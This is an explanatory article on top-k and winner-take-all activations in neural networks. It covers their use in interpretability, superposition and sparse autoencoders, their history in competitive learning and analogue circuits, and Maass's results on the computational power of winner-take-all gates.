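# Winner-take-all and top-k activations in the hidden layers of neural networks

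## What is a top-k activation, and why would it make a network easier to read?

A top-k activation, also known as k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest values in a hidden layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, it is plain winner-take-all. The idea goes back to models of biological circuits in the 1980s, and engineers have since tried it for purposes ranging from resisting attacks to saving computation. Much of the current interest comes from interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. A layer seems easier to read if eight units are active than if several thousand are, but how much easier depends on what each of the eight represents.

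### Units, layers and the residual stream

A network handles its input (an image, a sentence) as a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes this vector through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and each consists of units, often called neurons. A unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation:

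z_j = w_j · x + b_j

An activation function then converts the pre-activation into the value that the unit passes on. Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. The most familiar one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A unit is active on an input when its output is not zero. Training repeatedly computes how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error (the gradient) and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

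Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep one vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while MLP layers work on each token alone. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) writes the MLP layer as

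MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x comes from the residual stream and φ is the activation function. The matrix W_in expands the vector into many units, and W_out projects their outputs back to the original size. In the small language model that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use for most of their experiments, 256 numbers per token become 8,192 units. Each column of W_out belongs to one unit: it is the vector which that unit adds to the residual stream, scaled by how active the unit is. Apart from the bias, the layer's output is therefore a sum with one term per active unit, and a rule that cuts the number of active units shortens the sum.

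### Keeping the k largest

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, define the function for a layer of N values y as follows:

φ_k(y)_j = y_j if y_j is among the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise

If several values tie for the last place, the units with the lowest indices win. Because layers differ in width, they do not fix k itself but a sparsity ratio γ, so that k is γN rounded down. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, give a version with an explicit threshold. They write τ_k(x) for the k-th largest value in the layer, and then

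y_i = f(x_i) if x_i ≥ τ_k(x), and 0 otherwise

where f is an ordinary activation function such as ReLU.

Suppose a layer of six units has the pre-activations (3.0, −1.0, 2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.5). For top-2, the threshold is the second largest value, 2.5, and only the first and last units reach it.

| Rule | Output | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (3.0, 0, 2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.5) | 5 |
| Top-2 | (3.0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2.5) | 2 |
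| Winner-take-all (top-1) | (3.0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Local winner-take-all, groups of two | (3.0, 0, 2.0, 0, 0, 2.5) | 3 |

Local winner-take-all, in the last row, splits the layer into small fixed groups and keeps one winner in each.

Top-k differs from ReLU in its threshold as well as in the number of zeros. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, point out that ReLU has a threshold of 0, whereas the top-k threshold adapts to the k-th largest activation. If we subtract 2 from all six values, ReLU leaves only two units active, while top-2 picks the same two winners as before. If we instead raise the third of the original values from 2.0 to 2.6, the sixth unit drops from 2.5 to zero, although its own input has not changed. The units compete in this sense, and a losing unit also receives zero gradient from that input.

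Implementations differ in how they handle negative values. If fewer than k pre-activations are positive, the bare top-k rule lets some negative ones through. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, used the bare rule in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. Selection was the only nonlinearity, so for a given set of winners the network computes a linear function. Korznikov and colleagues apply ReLU first, so at most k units are active. The choice seems to matter little. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, added a ReLU in their code and found the training curves indistinguishable, because the k largest values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of k.

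### Related rules with similar names

In the definition above, the units of a layer compete with each other on each input. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, instead compared each unit's activations across a mini-batch, the group of examples that the network processes in one training step. They kept the highest k percent of each unit's activations and set the others to zero. Every unit is then active on some inputs, but a particular input may have many active units or hardly any.

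*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead of to each input. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest values, however they are spread across the inputs. The average is still k active units per input, but in the paper's tests some inputs had only one and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so whether a unit is active no longer depends on the other units' values.

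Other variants, such as *Sparsely Activated Networks* (2019) and *AbsTopK* (2025), select by absolute value and keep the sign. This changes nothing in the six-unit example, but if the second value were −4.0, it would be selected by absolute value and not by ordinary top-k. A unit that can be selected with either sign can also represent two opposite concepts. *AbsTopK* presents this as an advantage, though a reader then needs to know the sign as well as which unit is active to tell which concept is present.

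The effect of the rule also depends on where in a transformer it is applied. Korznikov and colleagues apply it to the MLP units. Each MLP layer then adds at most k columns of its output weight matrix to the residual stream, but the stream stays dense because it accumulates the contributions of all layers. Takahashi and colleagues apply the rule to the hidden states that pass from layer to layer, which keeps only 64 of the residual stream's 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates in all but the last two layers. Mixture-of-experts models also activate only part of a layer, but they use a router to select whole sub-networks of many units, whereas top-k selects single units by their own pre-activations.

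### Why ordinary units are hard to read

Interpretability researchers use the word *feature* for a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the past tense in a sentence or a dog's snout in a picture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. Their working definition, which they call slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit.

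A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Units like this are a serious obstacle to reading a network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an attempt by Bills and colleagues in 2023 to explain the individual units of GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations fitted well for more than 1,000 units but failed for the vast majority.

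Monosemanticity is a matter of degree, and *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proposes a way to measure it. A unit's energy on a cluster of inputs is its mean squared activation over that cluster, and a specialised unit counts as monosemantic if more than half of its energy comes from its own cluster. The measure requires inputs that are divided into clusters, and there is no agreed way to divide natural text.

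Nothing in an ordinary residual stream encourages features to line up with single units. One can multiply the vector by any invertible matrix M and build M⁻¹ into the weights that follow, and the model computes exactly the same thing with different coordinates. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a basis non-privileged. An activation function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. MLP units therefore form a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with single units but doesn't force them to. Applying top-k to the residual stream has the same effect there, because the k largest coordinates before a rotation are generally not the k largest after it.

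The superposition hypothesis is the best-known explanation of why features fail to line up with individual units. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction (a particular combination of units) and letting the directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since the activation of one feature looks like a slight activation of others. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two overlapping features seldom occur together, so interference does little harm.

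*Toy Models of Superposition* shows this with five features and only two dimensions to hold them. With dense features, the trained network represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction, and the network must filter this out or tolerate it. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

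Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. A network with more features than units must have some polysemantic units. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that a network with only as many features as dimensions can have them too, if it stores the features in a rotated basis so that every unit mixes several. So even if top-k removed superposition, the units would not necessarily be readable.

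### Extracting features from a finished model

If features are overlapping directions, one can also try to recover them after training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sparse sum of learned directions. In the version of Gao and colleagues, an activation vector x goes through two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

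Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. The columns of W_dec are the directions, and the code z usually has many more entries than x. In their main run, for example, Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU-based SAE to rewrite 512 units as 4,096 features. A transcoder has much the same structure, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it has to imitate the computation as well as its result. SAEs and transcoders may use the top-k rule internally, but they leave the language model under study unchanged, whereas a model with top-k layers uses the selected units in its own computation.

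In either case, researchers usually use cross-entropy loss and perplexity to measure how much worse the sparse version predicts text. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens.

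### Specialised units or sets of winners

There are two rival expectations about how top-k affects what units mean. Korznikov and colleagues hold that in a wide layer with a small k "each neuron must specialise". A unit that won on many unrelated inputs would push the residual stream in the same direction each time, with few other active units to correct the error. Top-k also weakens features that are spread over many units. If a feature gives all six units of a layer a pre-activation of 1.0, top-2 deletes two thirds of it, whereas a feature carried by a single unit is kept whole. *Softmax Linear Units* makes the same argument for a gentler form of competition, in which large values shrink small ones without removing them.

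The other expectation is that the network encodes features in sets of winners. Top-2 lets two units pass, so a feature need not rely on just one. Four units form six pairs, so under top-2 they could represent six features, with each unit taking part in three of them. Each unit would then be polysemantic on its own, and only the pair would have a single meaning. This is a combinatorial code, and in larger layers the number of possible sets grows far beyond the number of units. The idea is old, and Barez and colleagues cite work from 1986 by Hinton and others on how a network can spread the representation of a concept over several units. Ahmad and Scheinkman analyse sparse activity in this way. In their account, two patterns match if they share enough active units, for instance 12 out of 24, so the match doesn't depend on any single unit.

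If units specialise, a reader can understand the layer from a short description of each unit, based on the inputs on which it wins. If the network instead uses sets of units, those descriptions remain mixtures and the reader has to interpret the winners together, although there are far fewer of them than active units in a dense layer. Much may depend on k, since with k = 1 there are no combinations within a layer. Even then, a unit can have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues found such polysemantic units in models trained with only one unit active at a time. They attribute this to cross-entropy loss, under which a model often does better if one unit covers several features ambiguously than if that unit represents one feature cleanly and ignores the others.

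## Where did competition between units come from, and what did early networks learn with it?

Competition between units began as an idea about the brain. In the 1960s, Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys that respond to bars of light at a particular orientation. The only proposed explanation was that genes determine the wiring. In *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex*, von der Malsburg (1973) argued that this would require a huge amount of genetic information, and simulated a network that could develop such cells through learning, starting from random connections.

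### Orientation cells from random wiring

The model had 169 excitatory and 169 inhibitory cells, arranged in a sheet. Nineteen input fibres connected to every excitatory cell with random strengths. The nine stimuli were bars at different orientations, and each switched on seven of the fibres. Excitatory cells excited their immediate neighbours, while inhibitory cells suppressed excitatory cells slightly further away. As a result, small clusters of cells fired together and the cells around them stayed silent.

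Whenever a fibre and a cell were active together, the connection between them grew in proportion to both activities. The simulation then rescaled all the connections into that cell so that their sum stayed constant, which means that one connection could only grow at the expense of others. Von der Malsburg counted how the 169 excitatory cells responded before and after learning, where one round presents all nine stimuli:

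| Cells that responded to | Before learning | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous range of orientations | 87 | 118 | 147 |
| Several separate ranges | 70 | 8 | 1 |
| No stimulus | 12 | 43 | 21 |

In today's terms, the cells with several separate ranges resemble polysemantic units, and learning removed all but one of them. Inhibition contributed by suppressing a second range in 20 cells, although learning never changed the inhibitory connections. Single meanings were easy to achieve in this test, however, because the network had 169 cells for nine stimuli and did not require superposition. The ranges were also fairly broad. After 100 rounds, only eight cells responded to a single stimulus, and most of the others responded to two to four neighbouring ones.

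### The competitive learning rule

Grossberg developed a similar scheme mathematically in *Adaptive pattern classification and universal recoding* (1976). In 1985, David Rumelhart and David Zipser reduced it to a very simple form, which they called competitive learning. They divided each layer into clusters of units. In each cluster, a single winner outputs 1 and the other units output 0.

Suppose that a pattern switches on n input lines. Each unit has a total weight of 1, which it spreads over all the lines, and the unit with the largest weighted input wins. The winner then changes each of its weights by

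Δw_i = g (x_i / n − w_i)

where x_i is 1 if line i is active and 0 if not, and g is the learning rate. The losers do not change. In other words, the winner takes a fraction g from each of its weights and shares the total equally among the active lines, which moves its weight vector towards the input.

This example has two units and five lines, with g = 0.5 to make the steps large. Unit A starts with the weights (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and unit B with (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3).

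| Active lines | Input to A | Input to B | New weights of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | A: (0.40, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05) |
| 4 and 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | B: (0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.35, 0.40) |
| 2 and 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | A: (0.20, 0.425, 0.30, 0.05, 0.025) |

At the start, the third pattern would have given both units an input of 0.40. After two updates, A clearly wins it because it shares line 2 with the first pattern. If the three patterns continue to appear equally often and g is small, A's weights settle around (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0), which is the average of the two patterns it wins. B's weights settle around (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). More generally, Rumelhart and Zipser showed that for patterns of equal size, each weight becomes proportional to the probability that its line is active when the unit wins.

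This procedure is an incremental form of clustering related to k-means, the standard algorithm that assigns each data point to the nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. A unit's weights can therefore be read as the typical input of its group. Grossberg proved that the grouping is stable if the patterns are sparse enough or there are enough units. Otherwise, a pattern can keep moving from one unit to another.

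Teuvo Kohonen's self-organising maps, from 1982, added a spatial arrangement by placing the units on a grid, usually two-dimensional. The winner's neighbours on the grid also move towards the input, by an amount that falls with their distance from the winner, and the neighbourhood shrinks during training. Nearby units end up responding to similar inputs, much as nearby cells in von der Malsburg's sheet came to prefer similar orientations.

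### What single units came to stand for

In one experiment, Rumelhart and Zipser trained a network on the unlabeled letter pairs AA, AB, BA and BB, presented as dots on a 7 by 14 grid of input lines. With two units in the cluster, each unit learned to detect a letter in a particular position. In some runs, one unit won for AA and AB and the other for BA and BB, so they distinguished the first letter. In other runs, they distinguished the second. With four units in the cluster, each unit became a word detector that won for exactly one pair.

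What a unit represented therefore depended on how many units it competed with. A unit that distinguished the first letter also had considerable weight on the input lines for the second position, because those lines were often active when it won. But the other unit had the same weights on those lines, so they did not affect which of the two won.

A second experiment, which used the six horizontal and six vertical lines of a 6 by 6 grid, was less successful. Each of the cluster's two units typically won for three horizontal and three vertical lines, instead of one unit taking each orientation. The learning rule measures similarity by overlap, and parallel lines share no points, whereas every horizontal line crosses every vertical one. Although only one unit was active at a time, it did not indicate the line's orientation.

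Rumelhart and Zipser got around this by adding a teaching signal to the input. One fixed pattern accompanied every horizontal line, and another accompanied every vertical line. In a cluster of four units, two then split the horizontal lines between them and the other two split the vertical lines, and they continued to do so without the signal. To get a single unit that responded to all horizontal lines, Rumelhart and Zipser needed another layer, which received the winners of two such clusters as input.

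Several clusters can also form a combinatorial code. If one cluster of two units distinguishes the first letter and another the second, the word can be identified only from both winners together. The basic rule does not guarantee this, because both clusters may learn to distinguish the same letter. Rumelhart and Zipser mentioned that making the clusters repel one another would solve the problem, but they did not pursue it.

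### Units that never won

The letter experiments exposed a weakness of the rule. Many points of the grid were blank in every letter, and a unit that happened to start with most of its weight on the lines from those points could lose every time. Because only winners learn, it would then never improve. Such units are now called dead units. Von der Malsburg's network also had silent cells, but some of them recovered. One cell responded to nothing for the first 20 rounds, then its neighbours occasionally pushed it over the threshold and it rapidly became selective.

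Rumelhart and Zipser tried two remedies. In leaky learning, the losers also move towards the input, but with a learning rate about a tenth of the winner's. If the losers' rate is 0.01, a loser's weight on lines that are never active halves in about 69 presentations, and the lost weight moves to lines that are in use. Eventually the unit comes close enough to some patterns to win them. The second remedy adjusts each unit's threshold, making the unit more sensitive whenever it loses and less sensitive whenever it wins. Both methods gave similar results.

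In 1988 Duane DeSieno proposed a "conscience" for units that win too often. Each of N units keeps a running estimate p_j of the share of inputs that it wins, and the winner is the unit with the smallest value of

‖x − w_j‖² − C (1/N − p_j)

where the first term is the squared distance between the input and the unit's weights, and C sets the strength of the correction. With ten units, a unit that wins 40% of the time has a handicap of 0.3C, while a unit that never wins has a bonus of 0.1C. Only the winner learns, as before.

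The conscience pushes all units towards equal use, which can conflict with having each unit represent one group of inputs. If ten units must each win about 10% of the inputs, a group that makes up 2% of the inputs has to share a unit, and a group that makes up 40% has to be split among several. Later methods for preventing units in top-k layers from going unused have to balance the same two goals.

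### How a circuit finds the winner

A computer program can find the largest value by comparing them, but a brain or an analogue chip has to find it through the connections between its units. The usual mechanism is mutual inhibition, in which each unit repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the other units' activity from its own. Suppose three units start at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, the fraction is 0.3, and activity cannot fall below zero. After one step they are at 0.61, 0.35 and 0. The second unit receives more inhibition than it gives and falls to 0.17, 0.02 and then 0, while the first settles at about 0.45.

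The strength of the inhibition must suit the number of active units. With a fraction of 0.9, the same three units all fall to zero in the first step. *Dynamically-Adaptive Winner-Take-All Networks* describes a network of 100 units that oscillated wildly with an inhibitory weight of only 0.2. It also reports that designers generally had to tune such networks by hand.

Grossberg analysed circuits in which each unit also excites itself. If a unit's signal grows faster than its activity, the unit with the largest input suppresses the others, but if the signal is proportional to activity, the circuit preserves the relative sizes of the inputs. Xiao and colleagues date the start of winner-take-all networks to Grossberg's 1982 work, although he had published on the subject as early as 1973.

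Competition can also require a lot of wiring. If every unit inhibits every other, 170 units need 28,730 connections. In the late 1980s, Lazzaro, Ryckebusch and colleagues designed a chip that replaced these connections with one shared wire, whose length grows in proportion to the number of units (*Winner-Take-All Networks of O(N) Complexity*). Each unit has two transistors: one feeds current onto the wire, and the other draws an amount of current that depends on the wire's voltage. The largest input sets this voltage, so the second transistor in every unit is set to draw as much current as the winner's. A unit with a smaller input cannot supply that much, so its output falls to almost zero.

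The winner's output was proportional to the logarithm of its input over four orders of magnitude. Circuits with more than 170 inputs worked correctly in systems for locating sounds and stereo vision. Lazzaro and colleagues also built a local version, in which a winner suppresses only the units near it, so several winners can be active in different places.

Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa (1988), in *On the K-Winners-Take-All Network*, extended the principle from selecting the largest of N numbers to selecting the K largest. They used the continuous Hopfield model, a network of interconnected units whose activity changes until it reaches a stable state. A simplified case shows how such a network can settle on exactly K winners. Each winner outputs +1 and each loser −1, and every unit subtracts the outputs of all the others from a constant input of 2K − N. With exactly K winners, the outputs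 add up to 2K − N, so each winner receives a net input of +1 and each loser −1, and nothing changes. If there is one winner too many, the winners receive −1 and the weakest drops out first. If there is one too few, the losers receive +1 and the strongest becomes a winner.

### Competition in networks trained by backpropagation

Rumelhart and Zipser could influence what their units learned only by changing the input. In the same year, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) described backpropagation, which computes the gradient for the weights of hidden layers. For backpropagation to work with competing units, the winner's output has to vary smoothly with its weights. The early K-winners networks gave only yes-or-no outputs, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and a small change in a weight usually doesn't change such an output. Top-k activations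 pass on the winners' values instead, so the gradient can flow through them.

A winner with pre-activation z then changes its weights by

Δw_i = −η δ x_i

where η is the learning rate and δ is the rate at which the error rises with z. The losers still do not move on that input. The winner, however, moves towards the input only if more activity from this unit would lower the error. If it would raise the error, the winner moves away.

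The result about typical inputs therefore no longer applies. If the task requires it, backpropagation can group patterns that have nothing in common on the surface, such as the six horizontal lines. Competitive learning could not do this without help. But backpropagation can also let a unit win on several dissimilar kinds of input if its output is useful for all of them, and the unit's weights need not resemble any of these inputs.

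Some researchers kept the link to biology after this change. Rafati and Noelle (2019), in *Learning sparse representations in reinforcement learning*, added a k-winners rule to the hidden layer of a backpropagation network as a model of inhibition in the cortex. The rule subtracts the same number from every pre-activation. This number lies a quarter of the way down from the k-th largest pre-activation to the next largest. For the values (3.0, −1.0, 2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.5) and k = 2, it is 2.375, which leaves the first unit at 0.625, the last at 0.125 and all the others below zero. In their simulations, about 10% of the hidden units won on each input, and those units learned from error signals based on the reward.

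## What can a winner-take-all unit compute that threshold and sigmoid units cannot do as cheaply?

By the late 1980s engineers could build efficient winner-take-all circuits, but there was hardly any theory about what such a circuit adds to a network of ordinary units. Maass (2000) addressed this question in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*. He treated a whole competition as a single gate, ignoring its internal workings, and compared it with the gates that circuit theorists usually study.

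### The gates

A threshold gate outputs 1 if α_1x_1 + … + α_nx_n ≥ Θ, and 0 otherwise, where the α_i are weights and Θ is the threshold. A sigmoid gate replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve. A winner-take-all gate receives n numbers and outputs n bits:

b_i = 1 if x_i > x_j for all j ≠ i, and 0 if x_j > x_i for some j

In the k-winner version, b_i = 1 exactly when x_j > x_i for at most k − 1 indices j. This gate's outputs are binary, like those of the early K-winners networks.

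The soft version outputs a number between 0 and 1 that depends on rank:

r_i = π((|{j : x_i ≥ x_j}| − n/2) / k)

where π leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and cuts off anything outside that range. Here k is not the number of winners but the number of ranks over which the output climbs from 0 to 1. For the six values used earlier, (3.0, −1.0, 2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.5), and k = 3, the outputs are (1, 0, 1/3, 0, 0, 2/3). Only the order of the inputs matters. Softmax, the more common soft version, also depends on how far apart they are.

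### Threshold gates have to compare every pair

Maass's first theorem is that replacing a winner-take-all gate on n ≥ 3 inputs with a feedforward circuit of threshold gates takes at least n(n − 1)/2 + n gates, regardless of the circuit's depth or weights. The obvious design uses exactly this many gates, with one to compare each pair of inputs and one per input to check whether that input won all its comparisons.

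No design can use fewer gates. Suppose two inputs x_i and x_j have the same value, well above all the others. A tiny change in x_j now decides which of them wins, so the first gate to switch must receive x_j directly. It cannot receive x_j alone, because such gates switch at only finitely many points, and we can choose a common value away from them. Nor can it receive a third input x_k. We can place the other inputs where moving them slightly switches no gate, then make the change in x_j so small that a slight move of x_k would have a larger effect on any gate that receives x_k. If the change in x_j switched such a gate, a slight move of x_k could switch it too, which contradicts how we placed the inputs. The gate must therefore receive exactly x_i and x_j, so each pair needs its own gate. None of these gates can be one of the n outputs, since each output depends on all the inputs.

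A feedforward circuit needs at least 14,535 threshold gates to compute winner-take-all over 170 inputs, whereas the chip by Lazzaro and colleagues computes an approximate version with 340 transistors. Feedback connections allow fewer threshold gates only if the circuit runs for longer, because a circuit of s gates that runs for t steps is equivalent to a feedforward circuit of s × t gates. If the number of gates grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, the running time must grow at least as fast.

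The bound applies only to networks that must give the correct answer for all real inputs without ties, not just for a finite set of them. It also depends on threshold gates outputting only bits. ReLU units can pass on numerical values, so a ReLU network can compare numbers in pairs and send the larger of each pair to the next round, using three units per comparison. For 1,024 numbers, this takes ten rounds and 3,069 units, and it finds the largest value but not its position.

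Computing the maximum takes many more units if the network has few layers. Safran (2026) proved in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* that a ReLU network with two hidden layers needs a width of about d²/8 to compute the maximum of d numbers exactly, which is about 131,000 units for 1,024 numbers. With three hidden layers and a large enough d, the width must still grow at least as fast as d^(4/3). *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* (2023) shows that a network with two hidden layers needs quadratic width even if small errors are allowed, provided that the weights are at most exponentially large.

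For small d, researchers are still working out how few layers are enough to compute the maximum of d numbers with no limit on width. In January 2026, Safran listed computing the maximum of six numbers with two hidden layers as an open problem. Myrisiotis (2026) proved that case by hand in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, and reports that computer-assisted constructions had reached twelve numbers by October.

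### One competition in place of a hidden layer

The second theorem shows, conversely, that a single k-winner gate can compute the same function as any two-layer circuit of threshold gates with one output bit. The gate is applied to weighted sums of the same inputs, and the sums need no negative weights. The two circuits may disagree only on a set of inputs with zero volume, and one can always shift this set away from any finite list of inputs. A single k-winner gate can therefore compute every Boolean function, meaning every function from bits to a bit.

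The proof first simplifies the output gate. The gate's inputs are bits, so its weights can be whole numbers, and three copies with weight 1 can replace a hidden gate with weight 3. This leaves only the weights 1 and −1. Maass then replaces each hidden gate that has weight −1 with its opposite, which outputs 1 whenever the original outputs 0, and gives it weight 1. Except for inputs exactly on a threshold, the circuit now outputs 1 if at least k of its n hidden gates output 1.

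Negative weights on the inputs remain. For hidden gate j, let P_j be the sum of the terms with positive weights and N_j the sum of the others with their signs reversed. The gate outputs 1 if P_j − N_j ≥ Θ_j, or equivalently if P_j ≥ N_j + Θ_j. Adding the positive parts of all the other hidden gates to both sides changes nothing, but it makes the left side the same for every gate:

S_(n+1) = P_1 + … + P_n

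S_j = N_j + Θ_j + (P_1 + … + P_n − P_j)

Hidden gate j outputs 1 exactly when S_(n+1) ≥ S_j. The circuit therefore outputs 1 exactly when S_(n+1) is greater than or equal to at least k of the other n sums, that is, when it is among the n − k + 1 largest.

Exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, is a small example. Write s for the number of inputs that are 1. A two-layer circuit can test whether s ≥ 0.5 and whether s ≥ 1.5, and subtract the second answer from the first. Maass's recipe turns this into three sums, A = 0.5, B = 2s − 1.5 and C = s, and a gate with one winner:

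| s | A | B | C | Winner | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | C | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | B | 0 |

A single threshold gate cannot compute XOR. With three bits, the corresponding question is whether an odd number of them are 1. The recipe now gives four sums, A = s + 0.5, B = 3s − 1.5, C = s + 2.5 and D = 2s, and a gate with two winners:

| s | A | B | C | D | Winners | Odd? |
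|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | A and C | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | C and D | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | B and C | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6 | B and D | 1 |

In the first table, each unit has one meaning: no input is on, one is, or both are. In the second, C wins for three of the four counts, and B and D each win for two. But each count has its own pair of winners, so the units form a small combinatorial code. The theorem guarantees only that the last unit gives the right answer, so the same recipe can produce either kind of code.

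The second theorem shows that one competitive step can replace all the other nonlinear steps, with inhibition confined to the competition. Maass considered this relevant to biology, since at most 15% of the neurons in the cortex are inhibitory. The theorem does not show that competition saves gates, because a threshold circuit needs only N − 1 comparisons and one gate that counts them to compute a single output bit of a k-winner gate with N sums. The quadratic gap from the first theorem arises when a circuit must supply all the outputs.

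### Approximating continuous functions

The third theorem replaces the k-winner gate with a soft one. For any continuous function from a closed and bounded set of inputs to the interval from 0 to 1, and any error ε > 0, there is a circuit with a single soft winner-take-all gate on positively weighted sums whose output is within ε of the function at every input. Maxout networks, which pass on the largest value in each group of units, are also universal approximators in this sense.

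Maass starts from the known result that one hidden layer of sigmoid-like units can approximate any such function. His units' output rises linearly from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. He rounds the output weights to multiples of a small step, replaces each unit with copies of equal weight, and eliminates the negative weights as before. He then approximates each ramp by a staircase of threshold gates. A shifted and rescaled count of the active threshold gates now approximates the function. The construction from the second theorem turns this count into the rank of one sum among the others, and the soft gate converts the rank into a number.

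The soft gate's output can be any continuous, strictly increasing function of the rank from 0 to 1, not just a linear one, which matters for analogue hardware. But the construction can be wasteful. If the original network has 50 hidden units whose output weights average ten steps in size, and each ramp becomes a staircase of 100 steps, the soft gate needs about 50,000 sums. Maass did not prove that the soft gate is ever more efficient than sigmoid units.

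### Reading one unit or reading which unit won

The second theorem keeps the number of sums moderate (polynomial in the number of inputs) only if the threshold circuit is of moderate size and its weights are moderate whole numbers. For example, given 20 numbered pairs of bits, a two-layer threshold circuit can determine whether the last pair with both bits equal to 1 is odd-numbered, using one hidden gate per pair and output weights 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on. Maass's recipe copies each hidden gate as many times as the size of its output weight, so this circuit would require 1,048,575 copies.

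Plain winner-take-all needs only 21 sums if we can read which unit won. Pair i gets the sum (i + 1)(x_i + y_i − 1), and one extra unit has the constant value 1. A pair's sum is i + 1 if both its bits are on and at most 0 otherwise, so the last pair with both bits on wins, and its number gives the answer. This construction is from *Nearest Neighbor Complexity and Boolean Circuits* (DiCicco, Podolskii and Reichman, 2024).

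No better construction can close this gap if only one fixed output counts. That output is an equally weighted vote among comparisons. DiCicco and colleagues show that two-layer circuits with moderate weights need more than polynomially many gates to compute it. Larger weights in the first layer would not help, according to an older result recalled in *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy* (Chattopadhyay and Mande, 2017).

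DiCicco and colleagues arrived at this through nearest-neighbour classification, which stores labelled points, called anchors, and gives an input x the label of the closest one. This is a form of winner-take-all, because the closest anchor a has the largest value of a · x − ‖a‖²/2. With k neighbours, a vote among the k closest anchors determines the label.

Allowing more winners can greatly reduce the number of units needed. One standard test is to decide whether two n-bit strings both have a 1 at an odd number of positions. Hajnal, Liu and Turán (2020) proved in *Nearest neighbor representations of Boolean functions* that with one winner, the number of anchors must grow exponentially with n. With k winners, DiCicco and colleagues put the minimum at 2^(cn/k) for some constant c, and a polynomial number of anchors is enough if k can grow with n.

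The proof replaces every possible set of k anchors with a single unit whose value is the sum for that set, so one winner is enough to select the best set. With 100 anchors and eight winners, this requires about 186 billion units. A network that uses sets can therefore be far smaller than the single-winner network the proof constructs from it, although this doesn't tell us which kind of code training will find.

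### How much can a few active units do?

Uchizawa and Abe (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Threshold Circuits of Sub-Linear Depth and Energy*, studied sparse activity without competition. They define a circuit's energy e as the largest number of gates that are active on any input. For the task of checking whether two strings of n bits have no 1 in the same position, they proved

n ≤ e d (log s + log w + log n)

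where d is the depth, s the number of gates, w the largest weight, and the logarithms are to base 2. A circuit with few active gates per layer must therefore have many layers, enormous weights or exponentially many gates.

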